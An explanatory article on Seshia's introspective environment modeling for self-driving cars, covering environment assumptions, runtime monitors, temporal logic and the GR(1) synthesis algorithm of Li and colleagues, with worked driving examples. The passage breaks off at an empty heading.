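# Introspective environment modeling: Sanjit Seshia's proposal that autonomous systems monitor their assumptions about the world

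## What problem was introspective environment modeling meant to solve?

Introspective environment modeling is a proposal for keeping autonomous systems, such as self-driving cars, behaving correctly in surroundings that nobody can fully describe in advance. Sanjit Seshia, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set it out in *Introspective Environment Modeling*, a short paper in the proceedings volume *Runtime Verification* (2019). Engineers analyze the system itself rather than trying to model everything it might meet. They look for conditions on its surroundings that guarantee it will behave correctly and that its own sensors can check while it runs. When a condition stops holding, correct behavior is no longer guaranteed, and the system can switch to a more cautious mode or call a human.

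Seshia had sketched the idea three years earlier with two Berkeley colleagues, Dorsa Sadigh and S. Shankar Sastry, in the 2016 article "Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence". They wanted strong evidence, ideally a proof, that an AI system meets requirements written in mathematics. The first difficulty is that such a proof has to make assumptions about the world.

### A proof and its model of the world

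Formal verification uses algorithms to prove that a design meets its requirements. It takes three inputs: a model of the system S, a model of its environment E (everything S interacts with), and a specification Φ, the property that S must satisfy. The verifier checks whether S and E running side by side, written S ∥ E in *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (Seshia, 2021), satisfy Φ. It may give a proof if the answer is yes, and it usually gives a counterexample if the answer is no, which is a step-by-step run of the system that ends in a violation of Φ.

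The verifier's answer holds only for the environment model E it was given. Suppose S is a car with automatic emergency brakes that detects objects 40 meters ahead, and Φ requires that it never hit a stationary one. Seshia gives a typical braking distance of 24 to 48 meters from about 20 meters per second (45 mph), depending on the road surface. If engineers model only the best surface, the verifier will return yes. The proof is valid, but the car will still hit the object on a road where it needs 48 meters to stop. In teaching slides that Hsu (2011) reused in *Specification & Temporal Logic*, Edward Lee and Seshia define a correct design as one that meets its specification in its operating environment.

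Formal verification had its early successes with systems whose E was easy to write down, such as cache coherence protocols, which keep a processor's several copies of the same data consistent, and device drivers, which let an operating system control a piece of hardware. The outside world can reach these systems only through a fixed list of signals or calls, so engineers can let it send any legal value and prove S correct for all of them.

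A car in city traffic has no such list. Its cameras and LiDAR (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) pick up part of the street, with noise, and the sensors themselves are hard to model. If a mattress slides off a roof rack, its position matters a great deal to the car behind, but perhaps no engineer thought to include that variable. Seshia points out that designers often use machine learning because the surroundings are too complex and uncertain to specify, and the same complexity leaves the verifier without a realistic E.

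If the verifier let the environment do anything, as in the device-driver trick, it would reject every design, good or bad. The logic is sound, since a system that survives every conceivable behavior also survives the real ones. But an unconstrained car in the next lane may swerve into the side of S at any moment, and no controller can prevent that. The verifier would therefore produce many crashes that real drivers would almost never cause. These failures are spurious: they come from the looseness of E and give the engineers nothing to fix in S. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems*, a 2014 paper that Seshia wrote with colleagues including Li and Sadigh, describes the same problem in the automatic construction of controllers. With too few constraints on the environment, the algorithm reports that no controller exists.

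So a narrow E yields proofs that do not cover the street, and a wide E yields no proofs.

### Parameters, dynamics, variables

How bad this is depends on what the designers don't know. Here x_E stands for the variables that describe the environment, such as the positions and speeds of other vehicles, and its dynamics are the rule by which it changes over time. Seshia separates three kinds of uncertainty.

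When the uncertainty is about *parameters*, the designers know x_E and the form of the dynamics but not all of the numerical values. For instance, they may know the physics of braking but not the friction of a particular wet street. Measurement and machine learning can estimate such values, or at least a range for them, and Seshia leaves this kind of uncertainty to those existing techniques.

Uncertainty about *dynamics* goes further, in that the variables are known but the rule for how they change is not. A car's LiDAR may report the position and velocity of each of five vehicles in the slow lane, but no equation predicts whether the second will pull out.

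Uncertainty about *variables* means that x_E, the list of environment variables, is incomplete. When engineers design the controller, they do not know how many vehicles will be on a given street, or whether an object in the road will be a vehicle. They cannot write rules of motion without knowing which variables those rules should describe.

The 2019 paper targets dynamics and variables. In the January 2021 slides for *Verified Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, Seshia ranks the unknowns by difficulty and gives each its own approach: probabilistic programming for parameters (with Scenic, a language from his group for describing scenes), models learned from data for behaviors, and introspective environment modeling for unknown agents and objects. This gives introspective environment modeling a narrower scope than the paper did, but the alternatives are weakest there, because estimating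 parameters or learning behaviors requires some idea of which agents and objects they belong to.

### Two ideas in one principle

"Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence" named five challenges: modeling the environment, writing formal specifications, modeling systems that learn, building computational engines that can handle such systems, and designing systems that are correct by construction. It paired each with a principle. The first was to model the environment by introspecting on the system and actively gathering data, two approaches that lead to quite different research.

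Introspection starts with S's controller, its sensors and Φ, from which an algorithm derives an *environment assumption*, Ψ. This is a condition on what S senses and does that guarantees S will satisfy Φ. Ψ contains no forecast. For example, it might limit how fast the car alongside can drift toward S's lane, but it would not include an estimate of how likely the driver is to exceed that limit.

Data gathering starts from E, and its product is a forecast. A good example appears in Seshia, Bajcsy and colleagues (2019), in *VeHICaL*, an overview of the research project that paid for part of this work. A self-driving car wants to know whether a nearby human driver is attentive or distracted. Call that hidden state θ, and let b_t(θ) be the probability the car's software assigns to it at time t. After the car makes a move u_R in traffic situation x_t and the human responds with u_H, the software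 updates by Bayes' rule:

b_{t+1}(θ) ∝ b_t(θ) · p(u_H | x_t, θ, u_R)

The software also chooses its moves partly to learn. Its reward is H(b_t) − H(b_{t+1}) + λ · r_goal, where H is entropy, a measure of the uncertainty in the estimate b_t, r_goal rewards progress toward the destination, and λ balances the two. Nudging toward the neighboring lane can therefore raise the reward simply because an attentive driver will react and a distracted one may not.

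All of this depends on p, a model of how people drive, so the forecast is wrong when someone drives differently from the model. Other work in the same overview reduces the problem by having the software estimate how far to trust its human model and plan more cautiously when that confidence is low. But someone still has to decide beforehand that there is a human driver to model. AI systems commonly keep a probability distribution over possible worlds and update it during operation, and Seshia makes a related complaint that people usually build the structure of that model by hand.

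The 2019 paper develops only the introspective half of the principle. The problem is to find Ψ given a system, a description of its sensors and a specification. The method uses no driving data, and machine learning comes up only as a remedy for unknown parameters. Engineers compute Ψ before deployment, and the system checks it during operation without revising it. Introspection is easy to confuse with the learning approach because both involve observing the surroundings. But the learning approach uses the observations to change the model of E, whereas introspection uses them to check whether Ψ still holds.

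*Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry's revision of the 2016 article, published in *Communications of the ACM* in July 2022, treats the two separately. It has three principles for each challenge, fifteen in all, and divides environment modeling into three problems. It uses probabilistic modeling to address uncertainty in general, introspection to address unknown variables, and active learning from data to address human behavior. As evidence that checkable assumptions can be extracted, it still cites the first algorithm, published by Li and colleagues in 2014 and demonstrated on simple cases, and it calls for more research to make the method practical.

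### Runtime monitors and temporal logic

The program that does the checking is a runtime monitor. It follows a system during operation and reports whether a stated condition holds. For example, a refrigerator that beeps when its door has been open for a minute contains a runtime monitor. The alarm needs a door switch and a timer, but it doesn't need to model why people leave the door open. Seshia wants checking Ψ to be roughly this simple. Ψ must be *monitorable*, meaning that a monitor can check it from available sensor data with little time and memory.

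Engineers usually state such conditions in a formal language so that an algorithm can reason about them and turn them into monitors. The paper uses linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes infinite sequences of states s₀, s₁, s₂, and so on. Three of its operators are relevant here, and each can be illustrated with traffic lights.

- G ("always"): G p holds if p is true at every step. Two crossing roads never have green together: G ¬(green₁ ∧ green₂).
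- F ("eventually"): F p holds if p is true at some step, now or later. A pedestrian at the crossing gets a walk signal sooner or later: F walk.
- X ("next"): X p holds if p is true one step from now. Whenever the light is amber, the next light is red: G(amber → X red).

Whether a monitor can detect a violation depends on which operators a rule uses. If both roads show green, the first rule is broken at that instant and a monitor can report it. No finite period of monitoring can prove the second rule, F walk, false, because a pedestrian who has waited an hour might still get the signal in the next minute. CMU's course notes on temporal logic give the standard terms, which are *safety* for properties requiring that something bad never happen and *liveness* for those requiring that something good eventually happen. The assumptions computed in the 2019 paper use only G and X, and a monitor can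 check them by comparing each state with the next.

Monitoring Φ directly would do little good. If Φ forbids collisions, for example, the monitor would report a violation only at the moment of impact. More ambitious monitors look ahead. One talk on the Porto program, listed by EasyChair (2019), presented a monitor for drones that must stay inside a permitted area. It calculates whether some sequence of control inputs over the next several steps would still keep the drone inside with high probability, allowing for wind and GPS error. Seshia looks ahead by monitoring Ψ, which is chosen to fail well before Φ can.

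### Handing control to a human

How much earlier the warning must come depends on who has to respond, and people are slow. The 2014 paper dealt with what the US road safety regulator then called Level 3 automation, in which the car drives itself under certain conditions and watches for changes in them, while the driver stays available to take over with a comfortable transition time. Li and colleagues cite driver reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, in which a car moving at 20 meters per second covers 20 to 50 meters. A driver who was not watching the road also has to work out what is going on, so an alarm that sounds when failure is imminent is little use. The driver needs *lead time*, the interval between the violation of an assumption and the earliest failure that can result.

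A driver who must keep taking the wheel gains nothing from the automation, so Li and colleagues also ask that the controller interrupt as little as possible. This conflicts with the need to warn the driver early, because the earlier a warning comes, the more often the danger doesn't occur.

This sort of handover was central to VeHICaL (Verified Human Interfaces, Control, and Learning for Semi-Autonomous Systems), a project that Seshia led with money from the US National Science Foundation. The award record, Seshia's *VeHICaL* (2018), gives its dates as September 2016 to August 2021. The project aimed to design controllers and human interfaces together, with provable guarantees, and one of its topics was the logic for switching or sharing control between person and machine. The work covered mathematical models of such systems, algorithms for learning and verification, the design of sensors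 and interfaces, and trials with semi-autonomous vehicles. The award totaled $4.6 million, according to TerraSwarm Research Center's announcement (2016), and its investigators worked at Berkeley, Caltech and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Grantome, which republishes federal grant data, puts Berkeley's share at $3.59 million.

The 2019 paper lists VeHICaL among its funders, but its one algorithm predates that project. Seshia says he took this material largely from the 2014 paper, which credits other grants. The algorithm was designed for a driver who needs a few seconds' notice, and the claim that it could also address the problem of unknown environments came later.

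## What must an environment assumption guarantee?

In ordinary verification, engineers supply a system S, an environment model E and a specification Φ, and check whether S satisfies Φ in E. Seshia replaces E, which nobody can write down, with a description of the sensors, Σ. The task is then to find an environment assumption Ψ such that S satisfies Ψ ⇒ Φ in every environment consistent with Σ. The formula Ψ ⇒ Φ means that Φ must be true on any run of the system where Ψ is true.

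| Symbol | Meaning | For a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| x_S | State of the system | Its own position and speed |
| y | Sensor readings that S receives | Positions and velocities of nearby cars |
| z | Outputs that S sends to its actuators | Braking and steering commands |
| x_E | State of the environment, unknown to the designers | Everything on and around the road |
| Σ | Sensor model: the sequences of readings that are physically possible | What a LiDAR could ever report |
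| Φ | Specification, written in terms of x_S, y and z | Never touch an object that the sensors detect |
| Ψ | Environment assumption, also in terms of x_S, y and z | The car alongside is not drifting over quickly |

The 2019 paper models S as a transition system, a set of states with rules for moving between them. The rule δ_S gives the states that can follow a given state and sensor reading, and the rule ρ_S gives the outputs that S can produce. A short time Δ passes between steps.

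Σ is the set of all streams of readings that the sensors could physically produce in some environment, rather than a map from each state of the environment to the readings it could cause, because engineers don't know the possible states. For instance, a LiDAR with a range of 300 meters never reports an object at 400 meters, so no stream in Σ includes such a reading. An environment is consistent with Σ if every stream it produces is in Σ.

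Neither Φ nor Ψ mentions x_E, which lets Seshia state the problem without listing what is on the road.

### How weak should the assumption be?

Setting Ψ to *false*, a condition that never holds, solves the problem but is useless. In logic, an implication is true whenever its left-hand side is false, so even a car that crashes every day satisfies *false* ⇒ Φ. Its monitor would sound the alarm continuously from the moment the car started.

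In *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann (2008) reject this solution because it gives the designer no information. They also reject assumptions that the system can violate through its own actions. Seshia lets Ψ mention the outputs z, so "S never brakes" is a possible assumption, and a controller could violate it by braking once and so be released from its obligations. Chatterjee and colleagues prevent this by requiring that some environment be able to keep the assumption true whatever the system does, a requirement that Seshia's 2019 problem statement doesn't include.

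Seshia wants the *weakest* Ψ, the one that holds in the most situations, because S has no guarantee in the situations that Ψ excludes. But for a finished system the weakest choice is Φ itself, since Φ ⇒ Φ is always true and anything weaker would admit a run on which S fails. A monitor for Φ gives no warning, so weakness alone does not make an assumption useful. In *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis*, Brenguier (2016) makes the related point that, for a controller not yet built, the specification is always a sufficient assumption but is too strong to be interesting, because it leaves the controller nothing to do.

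While engineers are still designing the controller, there may be no single weakest assumption that is sufficient. Suppose a car must commit to the left or right branch of a road before it can see which is clear. A controller that goes left needs only the assumption that the left branch is clear, and one that goes right needs only the assumption that the right branch is clear. The weaker assumption that at least one branch is clear is not enough for either controller. Chatterjee and colleagues give a short temporal-logic formula with the same structure.

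Designers may also have to settle for a Ψ stronger than the weakest choice if they want one that S can monitor efficiently and a human operator can understand, as Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017) acknowledge in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*.

### Cheap checks and early warnings

Besides the implication, the 2019 paper requires that S be able to check Ψ in time and memory that grow more slowly than the trace (the record of the run so far), and ideally don't grow at all. A car that samples its sensors every 5 milliseconds collects 720,000 samples in an hour. A monitor that rechecked all of them at each step would soon fall behind, but one that compares only the newest sample with the previous one does the same small amount of work each time. In 2014, Li and colleagues required the monitor to use only past and current data, not predictions, so that it could determine unambiguously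 whether the condition holds.

The other requirement is lead time between the failure of Ψ and any failure of Φ. Seshia's problem statement doesn't specify how much. Li and colleagues require a warning at least T steps before any unsafe state, where T is a positive whole number representing the human's response time. After the warning, the automatic controller must keep operating correctly for T − 1 steps while the human prepares to take over.

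Lead time must be a separate requirement because Ψ ⇒ Φ guarantees nothing once Ψ has failed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) makes this point about controllers synthesized automatically from such implications. Without lead time, a crash could follow one step after Ψ fails, before S could fall back on a weaker specification that preserves basic safety.

### From the world to the sensors

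What people want from a self-driving car is a property of the world, which Seshia calls Φ*. In the paper's example it is

G [dist(x_S, x_o) > 0 for every object o in Obj]

Obj is the set of all objects in the environment, and the formula requires the car's distance from each of them to stay above zero forever. S cannot check this, because it doesn't know everything in Obj. Seshia therefore replaces Φ* with a specification that S can check:

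G_[0,τ] [dist(x_S, x_o) > 0 for every object o in ObjSens(t)]

This is Φ. It covers only the objects that the sensors detect at the current time t, and only the next τ seconds.

Under the paper's "Proposition 1", a system that satisfies Φ in any environment consistent with Σ must also satisfy Φ* there. Seshia gives no proof, and the proposition is a requirement on whoever writes Φ and Σ. Taken literally, it is too strong for the example, since two seconds without a collision don't imply a lifetime without one. In the example, Seshia asks only that Φ imply the original property over the same two seconds.

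Undetected objects are a bigger problem. Suppose a mattress in the road reflects too little laser light for the LiDAR to register it. The readings are the same as for an empty road, so they belong to Σ, and the environment with the mattress is consistent with Σ. Since the mattress is not in ObjSens, Φ remains true as the car drives into it, but Φ* is false, so Proposition 1 fails. The monitor gives no warning, and a better Ψ would not help, because S cannot distinguish this road from an empty one.

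Proposition 1 fails here because Σ contains the possible readings but does not connect them to what is there. Engineers would have to add that connection, for example by assuming that every object within 40 meters produces a reading. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) makes this step explicit for a robot that searches for people. A proof about the robot's software can establish that the robot believes it has found a human. Proving that it has found one requires a further assumption, called "correct sensors", that the robot believes it can see a human if, and only if, the two are in the same grid square.

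Seshia concedes that realistic sensor models, with the noise and errors of real devices, are challenging to build, but argues that this should still be easier than modeling environments, because there are far fewer types of sensor than possible environments. He is partly right, since a car has only a few types of sensor and engineers can test each one. They no longer need to predict what an object will do, or even know what it is, as long as they know that the sensor will register it. But whether a LiDAR registers an object depends on the object's surface and size, the weather and whatever is in the way, so a sensor model that supports Proposition 1 has to cover much of the variety that Seshia hoped to avoid. Engineers who didn't think of a mattress when listing environment variables probably didn't test the LiDAR on one either.

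According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), a complete formal check is infeasible partly because the sensor is hard to model mathematically. The paper's method instead monitors the outputs of the neural network that interprets the sensor data.

### The lane-change example

Seshia works through one case by hand. A self-driving car S is traveling at 20 m/s in the left lane, with nothing ahead of it. Five cars, A to E, are moving slowly in a line in the right lane, and any of them might pull out. S's LiDAR has a range of 300 meters, which covers the whole scene, and measures every position and velocity perfectly. Lanes are 3 meters wide and cars are at most 2 meters wide.

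S samples its sensors every few milliseconds and reacts instantly. Its strategy is to drive straight ahead and brake when it detects an object moving into its path. Seshia takes the braking distance to be 40 meters and the stopping time to be 2 seconds, and sets τ = 2. The resulting assumption is

Ψ = G_[0,Δ] (v_A < 1 ∧ v_B < 0.5)

where v_A and v_B are the sideways speeds of cars A and B in meters per second. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance, so S can stop before reaching them whatever they do.

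The paper doesn't fully explain the two thresholds, but the following reconstruction gives the same values. A 2-meter-wide car centered in a 3-meter lane has half a meter to spare on each side. If S is also centered in its lane, the sideways gap between it and the line of cars is 1 meter. A car crosses that gap in 1 second at 1 m/s, or in 2 seconds at 0.5 m/s. The thresholds therefore fit if S reaches A after about 1 second and B after about 2. At 20 m/s, A would then be about 20 meters ahead and B about 40.

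The stopping time should be 4 seconds, not 2, because a car braking at a constant rate from 20 m/s averages 10 m/s over the 40 meters. It would cover that distance in 2 seconds if it didn't brake. To stop in 2 seconds, S would need to decelerate at 10 m/s², twice the 5 m/s² that a 40-meter stop implies. Even a 24-meter stop, the shortest in Seshia's typical range, takes 2.4 seconds.

The correction lowers both thresholds. If the other cars' forward speed is negligible, S now takes 4 seconds to reach B, so B's threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.25 m/s. S reaches A after about 1.2 seconds, so A's threshold falls to about 0.85 m/s.

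Even with corrected thresholds, a more serious problem remains. Ψ can be true when S checks it and Φ can still fail, because Ψ covers only the next few milliseconds and Φ covers the next 2 seconds. Suppose A is driving straight when S checks Ψ, then immediately swerves at 2 m/s and closes the sideways gap in half a second. If A was 20 meters ahead, S hits it at about 14 m/s (32 mph), even if S starts braking at 5 m/s² the instant the swerve begins.

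Seshia does say that S must re-evaluate the conditions at every step, so perhaps Ψ should be understood as a limit on sideways speed throughout the window. With the right thresholds, that version does imply Φ. But S cannot verify in advance that the limit will hold, and it detects the swerve only after the swerve has begun. S then has half a second before A is in its path, but needs 4 seconds to stop. The example therefore does not provide the lead time that the paper requires.

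### Stronger assumptions and slower driving

To guarantee lead time, Ψ has to limit how quickly a harmless situation can become a crash. Let g be the sideways gap between S and another car, v the other car's sideways speed toward S, and a the highest sideways acceleration that S allows for. In t seconds the other car can move at most vt + ½at² toward S. If S needs t seconds to stop, a stronger assumption would require

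g > vt + ½at²

for every detected car within the braking distance, and would also require that no car exceed a. S can check the inequality from current readings. If it stops holding, S brakes at once and has just enough time to stop, provided the other car stays within the limit a. Applying the condition to every detected car also means that designers don't need to know how many there will be, whereas Seshia's formula names A and B.

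But ordinary driving would violate this assumption. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets a target of at most 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration when automated lane-keeping systems change lanes. Another car accelerating at that rate from zero sideways speed would move 8 meters sideways in the 4 seconds that S needs to stop. The gap is only 1 meter, so the inequality would fail before any car had started to change lanes.

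More cautious driving can restore the inequality. A car accelerating at 1 m/s² takes about 1.4 seconds to cross the 1-meter gap. At the same braking rate, S can stop in that time only if it is going no faster than about 7 m/s (16 mph). Even then, avoiding all contact would also require assuming that the other car does not run into S after S has stopped.

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), uses this kind of reasoning for cars in the same lane. The rear car must keep far enough back to avoid hitting the front car whatever happens. This distance depends on both cars' speeds and allows for a response time before the rear car brakes. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the worst thing the rear car can do in that time is accelerate at its maximum rate. According to the summary in *Slow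 Down, Move Over* (2023), a car that loses the safe distance must carry out a predefined evasive maneuver within a set reaction time.

The United Nations regulation instead limits the cases in which the system must succeed. It has to avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if that vehicle keeps a constant forward speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it is about 0.3 meters into the lane. At that point the time to collision, which is the distance between the vehicles divided by their closing speed v_rel, must also exceed

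v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

At a closing speed of 20 m/s, this comes to about 2 seconds, or 40 meters. Car A's swerve falls outside the guarantee both because A is only 20 meters ahead and because it gets that far into the lane in about 0.4 seconds. Even in such cases, the regulation forbids the system to deactivate or unreasonably change its control strategy.

Seshia found the manual reasoning somewhat tedious even for this small example with a perfect sensor, and wanted an algorithm to generate the assumptions.

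## How can such assumptions be computed?

The algorithm in the 2019 paper, which comes from the 2014 paper by Li and colleagues, produces an assumption and a controller together. It starts from a specification that no controller can satisfy, works out how the environment would defeat every controller, and forbids enough of the environment's moves to prevent this. Seshia's formal problem starts with a finished S, so the algorithm solves a variant in which S doesn't exist until Ψ has been found.

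### Synthesis as a game

Controller synthesis means constructing a controller automatically from its specification Φ. Computer scientists treat it as a game between the system and its environment. At each step the environment picks the inputs, which are the sensor readings, and the system responds with outputs. The game never ends, and the system wins if the run satisfies Φ. If the system has a strategy that wins whatever the environment does, Φ is *realizable* and that strategy is the controller. Otherwise the environment has a *counterstrategy*, a plan for choosing inputs that forces a violation of Φ.

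Li and colleagues illustrate this with one input, x, and one output, y. To make their symbols concrete, let x mean that the road ahead is clear and y that the car moves. The specification has three parts:

- Assumption: GF ¬x. The road fails to be clear infinitely often.
- First guarantee: G(¬x → ¬y). The car never moves when the road isn't clear.
- Second guarantee: GF y. The car moves infinitely often.

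The environment wins by obstructing the road at every step. This satisfies the assumption, and the car must either break the first guarantee or stand still forever, which breaks the second.

The example belongs to a fragment of LTL called Generalized Reactivity (1), or GR(1), in which every specification has the form "assumptions imply guarantees". Each side can contain conditions on the starting state, rules that relate one step to the next, and fairness conditions, which require something to be true infinitely often. This restriction greatly reduces the computation needed for synthesis. According to *Realizability Is Not Enough* (2026), a paper on robot controllers, that computation is doubly exponential in the size of the formula for full LTL but only singly exponential for GR(1).

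### Earlier ways to repair a specification

Chatterjee and colleagues worked directly on the game graph, whose nodes are the game's states and whose edges are the possible moves. They first forbade any environment move after which the specification would fail even if both players cooperated. They then required the environment to make certain other moves infinitely often if it had the chance infinitely often. Finding the smallest set of such moves is NP-hard, so they settled for a set from which no move can be dropped.

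In 2011 Wenchao Li, Lili Dworkin and Seshia proposed a method that finds a counterstrategy, adds an assumption that rules it out, and repeats until the specification is realizable. As Cavezza and Alrajeh explain in *Interpolation-Based GR(1) Assumptions Refinement* (2016), engineers had to supply templates for the assumptions. A 2013 method by Rajeev Alur, Salar Moarref and Ufuk Topcu generated the templates automatically, but engineers still had to choose the variables to put in them. Cavezza and Alrajeh removed that choice by computing a logical explanation of why the counterstrategy defeats the guarantees and using the negation of that explanation as the assumption.

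In 2014, Li and colleagues added two requirements that the methods of 2008, 2011 and 2013 lacked. A running system must be able to check the assumptions with little computation, and a human driver must have lead time.

### The algorithm, step by step

The inputs are Φ and T, the number of steps of warning the human needs. If Φ is realizable, Ψ is simply *true* and the car needs no driver. Otherwise the algorithm goes through seven steps.

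1. **Build the counterstrategy graph.** Each node records a state of the game and whatever the counterstrategy has to remember. Each edge is a move that the counterstrategy permits, followed by a legal reply from the system.
2. **Contract the cycles.** The algorithm merges any group of nodes that can all reach one another into a single node, so the new graph has no cycles.
3. **Mark the failures.** A node with no way out is a failure, because the environment's next move leaves the system without a legal reply. A merged cycle is also a failure, because the environment can keep the game there forever and so violate a fairness guarantee.
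4. **Discard nodes fewer than T steps from a failure.** An alarm there would come too late. The 2014 text says to delete these nodes, but with T = 1 that would also delete the edges that its own toy example goes on to cut. The step works if the algorithm instead merges them into one target node.
5. **Weight the edges.** An edge into a failure costs 1. Any other edge leaving node q costs pen(q) × len(q) / c(q), where len(q) is the number of steps from q to the nearest failure, c(q) is the number of moves open to the environment at q, and pen(q) is a penalty that engineers set low enough to keep the cost below 1. With a penalty of 0.2, an edge from a node three steps from failure with four possible moves costs 0.15.
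6. **Find a minimum cut.** This is the cheapest set of edges whose removal separates every starting node from the target. Standard algorithms find it quickly.
7. **Translate the cut into logic.** Each cut edge becomes a formula G(a → ¬X b), where a describes the inputs and outputs at the start of the edge and b describes the inputs that the environment must not choose next. Ψ is the conjunction of these formulas.

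The algorithm then synthesizes a controller for the repaired specification, in which Ψ and the original assumptions together imply the guarantees. It also produces a monitor that alerts the driver when Ψ fails. If the environment has further counterstrategies, the procedure repeats.

In the step 5 formula, the cost rises with len(q) because calling the driver farther from a failure means a longer spell of manual driving. Dividing by c(q) reflects an assumption that the environment picks among its moves at random, so each move is less likely when there are more of them.

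Li and colleagues sketch a proof that the resulting controller meets four criteria:

- *Monitoring*: each part of Ψ compares one step with the next, so the monitor needs no predictions and almost no memory.
- *Prescient*: every cut edge starts at least T steps from a failure, so the call comes early enough.
- *Conditionally correct*: for the same reason, the controller stays safe until the call and while the driver prepares to take over.
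- *Minimally intervening*: the cut has the lowest possible total cost. This total ignores how often the car actually reaches each edge, unless engineers build that into the penalties.

The theorem requires two conditions, which are given in footnotes. Every failure must be at least T steps from every starting state, since otherwise there is no time for a warning. The counterstrategy must also force a violation as quickly as possible, because a slower one would make failures look further away than they are. The first condition is demanding for a real car. If a step lasts 5 milliseconds and a driver takes 1 to 2.5 seconds to react, T is between 200 and 500, but the toy example satisfies the condition only for T = 1.

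### The price of a simple monitor

In the toy example, three starting states are consistent with the first guarantee, and each has an edge to a single failure node where the road is obstructed and the car stands still. Cutting the three edges gives three conjuncts, which together simplify to

Ψ = G((x ∨ ¬y) → X x)

The left-hand side, x ∨ ¬y, is true in every state where the car keeps its first guarantee. As long as the car keeps that guarantee, Ψ requires the road to be clear at every step after the first. But if the original assumption, GF ¬x, is true, the road will be obstructed infinitely often, so the alarm is certain to sound.

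A much weaker assumption, that the road is clear infinitely often (GF x), would be enough. The car can then keep both guarantees by moving whenever the road is clear and stopping whenever it isn't. But GF x is a liveness property, like the pedestrian's walk signal, so no monitor can report a violation of it, and requiring a monitorable assumption rules out this natural choice.

The same choice arose in a hardware specification that Chatterjee and colleagues simplified from their own design work. A circuit must eventually grant every request, but must not grant one at the step after a cancel signal. The assumption that the cancel signal is never sent is easy to monitor, but a circuit built on it could ignore the signal. A better assumption is that after each request the cancel signal eventually drops, unless the grant has already come, but a monitor can't refute this assumption in finite time.

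Some of the drawback comes from the template G(a → ¬X b), which covers only one step ahead. Seshia notes that the approach extends to windows of k steps. In the toy example, engineers could assume that the road is never obstructed for more than ten steps in a row. This assumption can be checked with a small counter, is strong enough for the car to keep both guarantees, and doesn't conflict with GF ¬x. However, the published algorithm would not find it, because contracting the cycle in step 2 discards the number of steps the game has spent in the cycle.

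### Following another car

Li and colleagues implemented the algorithm as an extension of RATSY, a tool for GR(1) synthesis, and described one driving example in detail. Car A has to follow car B while car C moves around them. The road has two lanes of five squares each. A can see two squares ahead unless something blocks its view. At each step, A and C can advance up to two squares, and B can advance one.

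In the specification, the assumptions about B and C imply the guarantees for A. (The 2019 paper prints this implication backwards.) The guarantees include avoiding collisions and keeping B in view from one step to the next. No controller can satisfy these guarantees, because C can get between A and B. For example, if B is on square 8, C is on 5 and A is on 4 or 6, C can force a violation in one step.

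With T = 1 the algorithm returns an assumption with three conjuncts. Writing *start* for the opening position, p_A = 4 ∧ p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 1, they are:

- G(start → ¬X(p_B = 8 ∧ p_C = 5))
- G(start → ¬X(p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 3))
- G(start → ¬X(p_B = 6 ∧ p_C = 5))

The first forbids B to advance one square while C advances two. The others forbid C to advance while B stays put. If B and C keep to their lanes, they have six combinations of moves from the opening position, and Ψ forbids half of them. So even with the minimum cut, the controller would call the driver often if other cars moved at random.

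A also can't check Ψ with the example's sensors. In the opening position, A sees only squares 3 to 6, and C is behind it on square 1. The game treats C's position as an input that the controller always knows. Seshia acknowledges that the sensor model is highly simplified, and a realistic one would have to let the controller lose track of cars it can't see.

Seshia gives two other limits. The algorithm builds the whole graph explicitly, which is hard for large systems. Three cars on ten squares have at most 1,000 arrangements, but eight cars have up to 100 million. Li and colleagues needed an explicit graph to assign the weights, and left more compact symbolic methods for later. The approach also requires dividing the road into discrete states in a way that is meaningful for planning. Seshia suggests starting from existing methods for repairing specifications over continuous signals, but says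 they would need to be extended to highly adversarial environments.

### Controllers that make the assumption fail

A controller can satisfy "assumptions imply guarantees" by making the assumptions false. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* compares this to a football coach who promises a win if no player gets injured, and then injures a player. In *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (2026), a robot must do its job assuming that doors keep opening, and it wins by standing beside a door forever so that the door can't open.

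The toy example has this flaw. A car that never moves keeps the first guarantee, so Ψ and GF ¬x cannot both be true, and the repaired specification holds automatically. The algorithm can therefore return a car that stands still forever. The monitor may not reveal the problem either. If the road stays clear, Ψ holds and no alarm sounds, but the car still satisfies the specification because GF ¬x is false.

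One reply is to interpret the implication more strictly. Under the strict semantics common in GR(1) synthesis, the system must keep its safety guarantees for as long as the environment has kept its safety assumptions, even if the environment later breaks a fairness assumption. This stops a controller from breaking a rule now because it can make the environment fail later. But it leaves a gap that *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* illustrates with a system that must grant requests. The strict reading forces the system to give a grant that is due at the next step, but if the grant is due only "eventually", the system can withhold it forever without breaking the rule at any particular moment. The same gap allows the car to remain stationary. *Realizability Is Not Enough* finds that the problem persists for robot controllers built with slugs, a synthesis tool that uses the strict semantics.

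Chatterjee and colleagues require that the environment be able to satisfy its assumptions whatever the system does. This condition would rule out the toy example's combination of Ψ and GF ¬x. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes the condition as rather strong. The condition would also rule out the assumption that a door keeps opening, because a robot can always block the door, even though this assumption is reasonable for a robot that steps aside.

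A less restrictive remedy requires the controller to always leave the environment a way to satisfy the assumptions. Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck developed this for GR(1) in 2019 as "environmentally-friendly" synthesis, and *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* credits it with solving the door problem. It seems the most suitable repair for the 2014 algorithm, because it would change how the controller is synthesized without requiring a different monitor. In the toy example, though, Ψ would have to change first, because no controller that keeps the first guarantee can leave the environment a way to satisfy both Ψ and GF ¬x.

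### Permissive assumptions

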